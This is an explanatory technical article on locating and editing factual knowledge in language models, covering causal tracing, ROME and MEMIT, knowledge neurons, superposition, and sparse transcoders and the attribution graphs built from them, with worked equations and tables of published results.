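# Locating facts in language models with sparse transcoder circuits and choosing where to edit them

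## How a language model holds facts and how they are edited

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. Facts go out of date, models repeat errors from their training text, and retraining a large model for every correction costs too much. An editing method changes a small part of the model so that, for example, it completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Researchers often test edits with false statements like this because a model is unlikely to have learned them in training.

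Many editing methods first locate a fact inside the network and then write the new answer there. Researchers began by searching single neurons and soon moved to whole layers. Since 2025, some have searched the features of a transcoder, a wide and sparse substitute for one layer of the model, and traced how those features combine into an answer. Locating a fact more precisely ought to allow a more precise edit, though there is considerable evidence that finding a fact and changing it are different problems.

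### From tokens to an answer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. No layer replaces it; each one adds to it:

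$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{attn}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions, so information about "Tower" can reach the final token, "of". Because attention only reaches backwards, the model has no access to "stands in the city of" at the position of "Tower", so whatever it adds to the residual stream there cannot depend on the question that follows.

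The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term, which many papers call the "feed-forward layer", processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" gets the highest probability. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and one can ask how much each contribution affected the answer.

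An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. Leaving out normalization and bias terms,

$$a = \sigma(W_{in}\,x), \qquad v = W_{out}\,a$$

where $x$ is the incoming residual stream, $a$ lists the activations of the layer's neurons, and $v$ is the vector that the layer adds. The second equation is a weighted sum in disguise. If $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{out}$, then $v = \sum_i a_i w_i$: each neuron has one fixed output vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector goes into the residual stream.

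Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this sum as a memory lookup. Each row of $W_{in}$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the matching column of $W_{out}$ is the value that the layer returns when the pattern occurs. To test this, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text beginnings that most activated each key. Graduate students in language processing found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a particular last word, while those in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television series.

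The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether its top token matched the token that actually followed the key's strongest example. In the upper layers, the two matched in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, they almost never matched.

Their results also suggest that a fact may be hard to find in a single neuron. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of inputs the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron's value vector. The layer's top prediction therefore usually comes from a combination of value vectors rather than from any one of them.

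### What an edit has to achieve

Papers on model editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit $(s, r, o \to o^*)$ is a request that the model answer $o^*$ instead of $o$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$. In the running example, $s$ is the Eiffel Tower, $r$ is "stands in the city of", $o$ is Paris and $o^*$ is Rome.

Getting the one prompt right is easy. An editor could make the model answer "Rome" to everything. Researchers therefore score edits on three measures, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define as follows. Reliability is the share of edits for which the model's top answer to the edit prompt itself is $o^*$; the test prompt is "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", and the answer should be "Rome". Generalization is the same share over rephrasings, such as "In which city would a tourist find the Eiffel Tower?"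 Locality is the share of prompts outside the scope of the edit on which the edited model $f_{\theta_e}$ still gives the answer of the original model $f_\theta$:

$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim O}\; \mathbb{1}\{ f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_{\theta}(x) \}$$

with $O$ the set of out-of-scope prompts. "The Louvre stands in the city of" should still lead to "Paris". The definition compares the model with its earlier self and not with the world, so an old mistake that survives the edit counts as a success.

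The result then depends on which prompts go into $O$, and the two standard test sets choose them differently. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Its locality prompts keep the relation but switch to a nearby subject for which the old object is correct, as the Louvre prompt does. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering set whose rephrasings come from translating a question into another language and back, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) describes. For locality it uses a randomly drawn unrelated fact, so the subject and relation usually both change.

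High locality on CounterFact is stronger evidence than high locality on ZsRE that an edit left other facts intact. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on each new fact. The model's accuracy on unrelated facts in ZsRE fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but the share of neighboring subjects in CounterFact for which it gave the right answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues call ZsRE's locality score insensitive to damage, and an edit that also changes the model's answers about every landmark in Paris can pass the ZsRE test.

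Papers also score edits differently, so their results may not be directly comparable. Meng and colleagues count a CounterFact edit as successful when $o^*$ becomes more probable than $o$, even if a third token is more probable than both. Yao and colleagues require $o^*$ to be the top answer. *An Information-Theoretic Framework* uses a more lenient test for locality, checking whether the old prediction is still among the top five tokens.

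### Causal tracing and the rank-one update

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find which internal states carry a fact. The method compares three runs of the model on one prompt.

The clean run is ordinary. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", and the researcher stores every internal state along with the probability of "Paris". For the corrupted run the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens as soon as the model has formed them. The model has now lost most of the information about which landmark the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Paris" drops. The third run keeps the noise but restores one state, at one layer and one token position, to its value from the clean run. Everything after that point then runs on without further interference. The measure of interest is the recovery,

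$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

and repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of the states that can bring the answer back.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token ("Tower", in the example) in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Late layers at the final token also had strong effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer at that position. When Meng and colleagues restored only the output of one kind of layer at the subject's last token, MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention layers 1.6.

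Meng and colleagues added a control to test whether the MLP layers contributed to recalling the fact or only passed information along. They restored an early state as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted form. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, while restoring states in higher layers was mostly as effective as before. Freezing attention did not have this effect. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in an encoding of the subject and add its remembered properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies the relevant ones to the final token.

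If that account is right, we should be able to change the fact by changing one of those MLP layers. Their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), does this in three steps, all involving the matrix $W = W_{out}$ of a single middle layer.

It begins with a key $k_*$ for the subject. ROME runs the model on the subject's name after a number of short random openings and averages the neuron activations $a$ at the subject's last token. It then looks for a value $v_*$. By gradient descent it searches for a vector that, if the layer returned it at that position, would make the model answer "Rome". A penalty term keeps the continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what it was, so that the tower stays a tower. No weight has changed up to this point. Finally ROME changes $W$ so that the key retrieves the new value:

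$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which activation patterns commonly occur together, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The added term is one column times one row, so it has rank one. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the fraction and gives $W k_* + (v_* - W k_*) = v_*$, the intended output. For any other activation pattern $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda\,(k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k)$. This shift is small when $k$ has little in common with the Eiffel Tower's pattern, and the factor $C^{-1}$ reduces the weight of directions that almost all text shares. Among all the changes that satisfy $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, this one disturbs the layer's existing associations least in the least-squares sense.

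On CounterFact, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for practically every edit prompt in GPT-2 XL and for 96.4% of the rephrasings. Neighboring subjects kept their answer in 75.4% of cases, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Meng and colleagues ran the edit at many combinations of layer and token. It worked best at the subject's last token in middle layers, and generalization peaked at layer 18, which they took to confirm the tracing.

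*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to thousands of facts with an editor named MEMIT. MEMIT first computes the change needed in the residual stream at the last of several critical MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model). It then edits $W_{out}$ in each of those layers, from lowest to highest, so that every layer supplies a roughly equal share of the change.

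ROME changes something narrower than what a person would call a fact. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that its edits work in only one direction. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a prompt about famous towers in Rome needs a separate edit. Yao and colleagues found that ROME's edits to GPT-J carried over to 87% of rephrasings on CounterFact and 95% on ZsRE, but the model correctly answered only 46% of reversed questions and 51% of questions one step removed, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in.

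The same study also found that ROME held up for about ten successive edits to one model but had degraded by a hundred. *KLOD* (2026), which proposes a newer editor, finds that ROME and several other methods do badly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a more recent model. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) says the consensus in the field is that editors generalize poorly, but reports that several classic editors unexpectedly do generalize on the latest models in ordinary chat use. The best-documented results are for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and editors may do better or worse on current models.

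### Why single neurons make poor edit sites

ROME changes the response to a whole pattern of activations. A year earlier, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) tried a simpler approach: find the few neurons responsible for a fact and change only those. For each neuron in BERT, a model that fills in blanks, they raised the activation step by step from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded along the way. The neurons that scored high across many phrasings of the same fact were its "knowledge neurons", and each fact had about four.

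Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output vectors and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited randomly chosen neurons. This works as a proof of concept, which is how they presented it, but the method edited facts poorly in later comparisons. In Meng and colleagues' CounterFact test on GPT-2 XL, the new answer beat the old one in 28.7% of cases after editing, compared with 22.2% before.

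In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar and found that it worked just as well. In BERT, one neuron stood out for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Changing such neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed the model's top answer. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights hold patterns of token use, some of which happen to look like facts. Even if that conclusion goes too far, the search only finds neurons that influence a word, and this alone cannot show that they hold a fact.

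One difficulty is that neurons are not specialized. Geva and colleagues' annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. This is called polysemanticity and is usually explained by superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks.

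Superposition means that a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can give each feature one of these directions. The features then interfere, because an active feature looks like a slight activation of many others. If most features are absent from most inputs, this interference is rare enough to be worth accepting. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when the features were common, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when they were rare. Elhage and colleagues note that it is unclear how far their toy results extend to real networks.

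The layer's output is the sum $v = \sum_i a_i w_i$, so adding a vector $\delta$ to one neuron's output vector $w_i$ changes the output by $a_i\,\delta$ on every input that activates the neuron, including the dates and the program code, which reduces locality. The fact also draws on hundreds of active neurons, so changing four of them may not change the answer enough, which reduces reliability. ROME avoids much of this because $k_*$ is a direction across all the neurons of the layer.

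*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that directions may carry more meaning than individual neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) partly dissents, arguing in its title that neurons compare well with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks closely related to transcoders. Even an interpretable neuron may serve several purposes, though, and editing it can affect all of them.

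### Three meanings of "stored"

"Where a model stores a fact" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing them.

The location of a fact can mean the place where someone can read it. If a simple classifier can tell from the residual stream at "Tower" in some layer that the city is Paris, the information is present there, though the model may not use it. Location can also mean the place where an intervention changes the answer. Causal tracing measures this, as did Dai and colleagues when they set neurons to zero. For editing, the location that matters is where a new answer is best written. Changing parameters there should make the model answer "Rome", even when the question is rephrased, without changing its answer that the Louvre is in Paris.

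The place where a model holds a fact can also be the best place to edit it, and Meng and colleagues argued that this is roughly true at the subject's last token. But in their own data, late layers at the final token have a strong causal effect on the answer, yet when they edited the attention layers there, the model learned only to repeat the new answer by rote. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the fact was in the edited place beforehand, since a new association can override an old one from somewhere else. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that even among the MLP layers, causal tracing results do not show which layer is best to edit.

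## How a transcoder turns an MLP layer into sparse features

To get around the polysemanticity of single neurons, researchers use a transcoder, a second network that takes the same input as an MLP layer and produces nearly the same output. It has many more hidden units than the layer has, but only a few are active on each token. Researchers call these units features and hope that each one responds to a single recognizable pattern, such as a surname or a year. Others had already proposed transcoders, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) were the first to test them thoroughly, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

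### The equations and the training loss

A transcoder has the same form as the MLP layer:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP layer, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$. Its dot product with $x$ measures how well the input matches the feature's pattern, and the bias sets how good the match must be before the feature activates. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the feature's decoder vector. The output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation $z_i$, plus a constant vector $b_{dec}$.

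Vectors with two entries are enough to show the steps. Suppose that $x = (2, 1)$, that $b_{dec}$ is zero and that the transcoder has three features:

| Feature | Encoder vector | Bias | Match plus bias | Activation | Decoder vector | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
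| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 | any | (0, 0) |

The output is (1, 3). If the MLP layer's true output is (1.2, 2.9), the transcoder has an error of (0.2, −0.1).

To train a transcoder, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record what enters and leaves the MLP layer at each token, and adjust the transcoder to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

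Training doesn't change the language model. The first term of the loss is the squared error, 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 in the example. The second term is the sum of the activations, here 1.5, multiplied by $\lambda$, a number that the researcher chooses. Without this second term, the transcoder could use every feature on every token, and nothing in the loss would favor features that are more specialized than neurons.

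A higher $\lambda$ penalizes activations more, which gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy of the layer. Suppose that feature 2 stayed off in the example. The output would be (0, 3), the squared error would rise from 0.05 to 1.45, and the sum of activations would fall from 1.5 to 1. The loss would then be $1.45 + \lambda$ instead of $0.05 + 1.5\lambda$, which is lower only if $\lambda$ is above 2.8.

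Researchers hope that a network with only a few active features per token will learn features that match recurring patterns in text. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature makes sense to a person, so they check this afterwards by reading the passages that activate each feature most.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Before transcoders, researchers mostly used sparse autoencoders for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder has the same equations and penalty, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input, so its error term is $\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) \rVert^2$. It breaks down the vector at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder reproduces the step from one point to the next. A sparse autoencoder on the output of the example layer would receive (1.2, 2.9) and return nearly the same vector. Its features might show that the output contains "Paris", but not which parts of the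 input (2, 1) produced it.

To find that out, a researcher would have to trace features through the MLP layer. Doing this neuron by neuron is impractical because a sparse autoencoder feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. The researcher can instead measure how strongly an input feature affects an output feature on one prompt, but the result may differ on another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later feature. A measurement on one prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

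With transcoders, the connection splits into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. Take a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token position, with encoder vector $e_j$. Its activation depends on the dot product of $e_j$ with the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, each earlier layer has its own share of that dot product. Apart from a rescaling step, the earlier MLP layer's share is $e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. If the transcoder is a good copy, we can replace $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ with the weighted sum of decoder vectors $d_i$, and the share breaks up into one term for each earlier feature:

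$$\text{contribution of } i \text{ to } j = \underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

Suppose the later feature in the example has the encoder vector (1, 1). Feature 1 has a fixed link of 3 to it and an activation of 1, so it contributes 3. Feature 2 has a fixed link of 2 and an activation of 0.5, so it contributes 1. If feature 1's activation were 0.2 on another prompt, it would contribute 0.6, but the link would still be 3. On the first prompt, the two features contribute 4 in total, while the MLP layer's true contribution is 1.2 + 2.9 = 4.1. The remaining 0.1 is the transcoder's error and belongs to no feature. Circuit tracing keeps it as a separate error node, which limits how much a circuit can explain.

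The fixed part also lets a researcher study a feature without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a feature's encoder vector by the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens would activate it directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

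Fixed links can mislead because two features may be strongly linked but never active on the same text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that fixed links alone were often harder to interpret than the connections on a single prompt, and attributed this to interference between features. This matters less for locating one fact, since the researcher starts from a particular prompt.

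### The first tests

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoders, which make tracing easier, are also as accurate as sparse autoencoders and have features that are as easy to understand. They trained both on one layer each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using 60 million tokens of web text. Each transcoder and autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 24,576 for GPT-2 small.

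To compare interpretability, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer's input. The two networks had similar numbers of active features per token, 44 and 48. The researchers shuffled the features and looked for a pattern in the passages that activated each one most, before checking which network it came from. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's, and a possible one for 8 of each. A difference of three features in 50 could easily be chance, and they concluded only that the two networks were about equally interpretable. The difference was larger for features that seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, with 16 in the autoencoder and 6 in the transcoder.

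Dunefsky and colleagues compared the accuracy of transcoders and sparse autoencoders by replacing the MLP layer's output with the output of each and measuring how much worse the language model became at predicting the next token. At the same level of sparsity, transcoders did as well as sparse autoencoders or better in all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same rate for autoencoders, so better-tuned autoencoders might have done as well.

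Dunefsky and colleagues also compared features with neurons, which is closer to the question of where to edit. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. They kept only the most important features or neurons in the model's layer 10, switched off the rest, and measured how well the model still preferred later years. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because it raised the probability of all years about equally. Without that feature, a handful of features recovered most of the model's original performance, while matching them took many more neurons. So a behavior that is spread over many neurons can be concentrated in a few features.

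In another set of tests, they tried to work out what a feature responds to from its connections alone, without seeing the text that activates it. They correctly predicted that one feature in GPT-2 small responds to semicolons in citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", but failed to identify at least one other feature.

In a third case, transcoders partly lost the distinction between two uses of a word. A feature that responded to "caught" had an activation of 20.0 on "He was caught" in the original model, but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. A loss of detail like this could reduce an edit's locality even when the average error is small.

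### Other ways to enforce sparsity

Penalizing the sum of the activations is a crude way to keep few features active. It also penalizes large activations that are useful, so training sets them somewhat below the values that would give the most accurate output. Training can also lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, for example by halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoder vector, which leaves the output unchanged.

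Later transcoders mostly use one of two other activation functions. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the others to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example above, TopK with $k = 1$ and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.6 would both keep feature 1 at its full value of 1 and switch off feature 2. On other tokens, TopK would still allow exactly one feature, while JumpReLU would allow as many as pass the threshold. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that both functions make it easier to separate deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is.

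JumpReLU still needs a penalty. McDougall and colleagues penalize the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations and keep all decoder vectors at length one, which closes the loophole. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vectors and pass the result through a function that levels off. The penalty then barely rises when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger, so it comes close to counting active features.

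### Skip and cross-layer transcoders

The transcoders described so far are per-layer transcoders. Each one approximates a single MLP layer, so researchers train a separate one for every layer they want to study. Two common variants change what the features must reconstruct.

A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

$$\mathrm{TC}_{skip}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

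Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced the skip path $W_{skip}$ to correct a weakness of sparse networks. As long as the same $k$ features stay active, a transcoder's output can vary in at most $k$ directions, whereas an MLP layer's output can vary in far more. The matrix $W_{skip}$ handles the linear part of the layer's computation and leaves the rest to the features. McDougall and colleagues found that the skip path made both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders more accurate at the same sparsity. However, it can make facts harder to locate, because anything that passes through $W_{skip}$ appears in none of that layer's features. Researchers can still trace earlier features through the path because it is linear.

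A cross-layer transcoder is a single network for all the MLP layers together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues compute the reconstructed output at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

where $z^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. The reason for this design is that a model may build up or carry along the same piece of information over several layers. Per-layer transcoders would show a similar feature in each of them, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once, which makes for a smaller graph.

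A 26-layer model needs 26 decoder matrices for per-layer transcoders but 351 for a cross-layer one, because every layer needs a matrix for itself and for each layer after it. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. When they replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts, a better result than per-layer transcoders gave. The test was hard because it left out prompts on which the model was at least 80% confident and let errors build up from layer to layer.

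A smaller graph also may not be more faithful to the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that, in a toy model, the sparsity penalty can cause a cross-layer transcoder to replace a multi-step computation with one-step shortcuts. Cross-layer features are also less practical for choosing where to edit. A per-layer feature belongs to one MLP layer, so there is one matrix $W_{out}$ that an editor could change, whereas a cross-layer feature may write to a dozen layers, and finding it does not show which of them to edit.

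### A larger comparison with sparse autoencoders

Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison between transcoders and sparse autoencoders, this time using TopK and 8 billion training tokens, over a hundred times as many as Dunefsky and colleagues used. They trained sparse autoencoders, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on the MLP layers of Pythia-160M, and compared autoencoders with skip transcoders on three larger models.

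They also replaced the human judges with a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. For each of about 500 features, it read 40 passages that activated the feature, wrote an explanation, and used that explanation to judge new passages. The detection score is the share of passages where it correctly predicted whether the feature would be active. The fuzzing score measures how well it told correctly highlighted tokens from wrongly highlighted ones. Guessing would give about 50% on either. The last column shows how much the studied model's prediction loss rose with the substitute in place. All these networks have 32 active features per token.

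| Model | Substitute | Detection | Fuzzing | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Sparse autoencoder | 70.2% | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| | Transcoder | 78.7% | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| | Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 86.4% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | Sparse autoencoder | 72.7% | 78.4% | 0.49% |
| | Skip transcoder | 83.8% | 89.5% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 71.7% | 77.2% | 1.50% |
| | Skip transcoder | 79.4% | 85.7% | 1.00% |
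| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 75.8% | 80.5% | 1.60% |
| | Skip transcoder | 79.6% | 84.6% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did better on every measure in all four models, and Paulo and colleagues recommend using them instead of sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. Plain transcoders had features that were much easier to explain than the autoencoder's, but they raised the loss slightly more. The difference was larger with 64 active features, where the plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.46% and the autoencoder by 0.79%. This does not fit well with the earlier finding that plain transcoders are at least as accurate as autoencoders. In this experiment, the advantage in accuracy came from the skip path.

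The gain in interpretability is also larger than in the blind comparison, where the two kinds of network were about equally interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues used an autoencoder that takes the MLP layer's input, as a transcoder does, while Paulo and colleagues used autoencoders that take its output. Part of the gap may therefore come from which activations the features are computed from, rather than from what the network reconstructs. The different judges and training methods could also explain some of it.

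Transcoders and sparse autoencoders were about equally prone to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general one should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with L may stay off at "lion" because a "lion" feature is active. If the same happened with facts, a feature for landmarks in Paris might respond to most of them but not to the Eiffel Tower, and someone searching for the fact that the tower is in Paris could miss it. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for tracing circuits as well, but they did not test this.

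### Transcoders available in 2026

Training transcoders for a whole model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers who trace facts use sets that others have released. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for building attribution graphs, supports most of them. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the largest collection in December 2025, with transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. McDougall and colleagues trained each of these with and without a skip path. The table lists the main sets for open models, with the number of features where the developers give it.

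| Language model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | yes | 426,000 or 2.5 million features in all |
| Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | 16k or 256k features per layer | 256k or 512k features |
| Gemma 3, 4B, 12B and 27B | 16k or 256k features per layer | none |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | yes | 524,000 features in all |
| Llama 3, 8B Instruct | yes, with TopK | none listed |
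| Qwen3, 0.6B and 1.7B | yes | 20,480 features per layer |
| Qwen3, 4B, 8B and 14B | yes; 163,840 features per layer for 4B | none listed |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | none listed | yes |

The size given for Qwen3-4B is the size of its layer 10 transcoder, Hanna and Piotrowski's *10-TRANSCODER-HP*. The company bluelightai trained the cross-layer sets for the two smallest Qwen3 models on about 750 million tokens. Version 0.5.0 of the library added support for the Llama 3 8B set, according to decoderesearch's release notes for *circuit-tracer*. Qwen3-1.7B also has a set by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that breaks down the attention layers as well as the MLP layers, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

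Per-layer transcoders exist for open models of up to 27 billion parameters, while most cross-layer sets are for models of 2 billion or fewer. None of the sets in the table covers GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, the two models with the best-documented ROME and MEMIT results. To compare ROME and MEMIT with a method that uses transcoder features to choose where to edit, researchers must either rerun both editors on a newer model or train transcoders for an older one.

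## Tracing an answer back through the features

When every MLP layer of a model has a transcoder, a researcher can start from the answer "Paris" to a question about the Eiffel Tower and work backwards. They find the features that raised the answer's score, then the earlier features that activated those, and so on until they reach the words of the prompt. An attribution graph records these connections for one prompt. A rephrased question has its own graph, which may contain different features.

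Dunefsky and colleagues built their graphs by starting at the output, extending the strongest paths back one step at a time, and merging the paths they kept. They kept only a fixed number of paths at each length, so their method can miss an early feature that acts through many weak paths. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes a related method for GPT-2 small that combines transcoders with sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues kept the basic calculation but scored each node by its effect over all paths and pruned the graph afterwards. *circuit-tracer* implements their method for open models.

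### The nodes

The graph for "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" has four kinds of node:

- one for each token's embedding, the vector with which the model starts at that position;
- one for each active feature at each position, so that a feature active at both "Tower" and "of" has two nodes;
- one error node for each MLP layer and position;
- one for each likely answer, such as "Paris".

An answer node stands for a token's logit, the score the model gives it before turning the scores into probabilities. By default, *circuit-tracer* includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

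Embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges. Embeddings have none because the computation begins with the prompt. An error node does have a cause in the model, but the transcoder can't identify it, so tracing stops there.

### Holding attention and normalization fixed

Dividing the credit for an answer is easiest when the contributions add up, but in a language model they don't, because several steps are nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model", which gives the same results as the original model on one specific prompt but has far fewer nonlinear steps.

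They first replace each MLP layer with its transcoder and add the transcoder's error back as a constant. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, the error node adds the missing (0.2, −0.1), so later layers receive exactly what they received in the original model.

An attention layer computes an attention pattern, the weights that set how much each position takes from each earlier one. It also multiplies the vectors it takes by a fixed matrix before adding them to the residual stream. Multiplying by a matrix is linear, but computing the pattern is not. Ameisen and colleagues run the model once, record the patterns, and treat them as constants. They do the same with the divisor in normalization, where the model divides each layer's input vector by a measure of its size. Normalization then multiplies the vector by a constant, which is linear.

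The only nonlinear step left is the one in each feature that determines whether it is active. The input to that step, the feature's match plus bias, is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The local replacement model is built to reproduce every activation and the final probabilities exactly, so this agreement doesn't prove that the original model computes the answer the same way.

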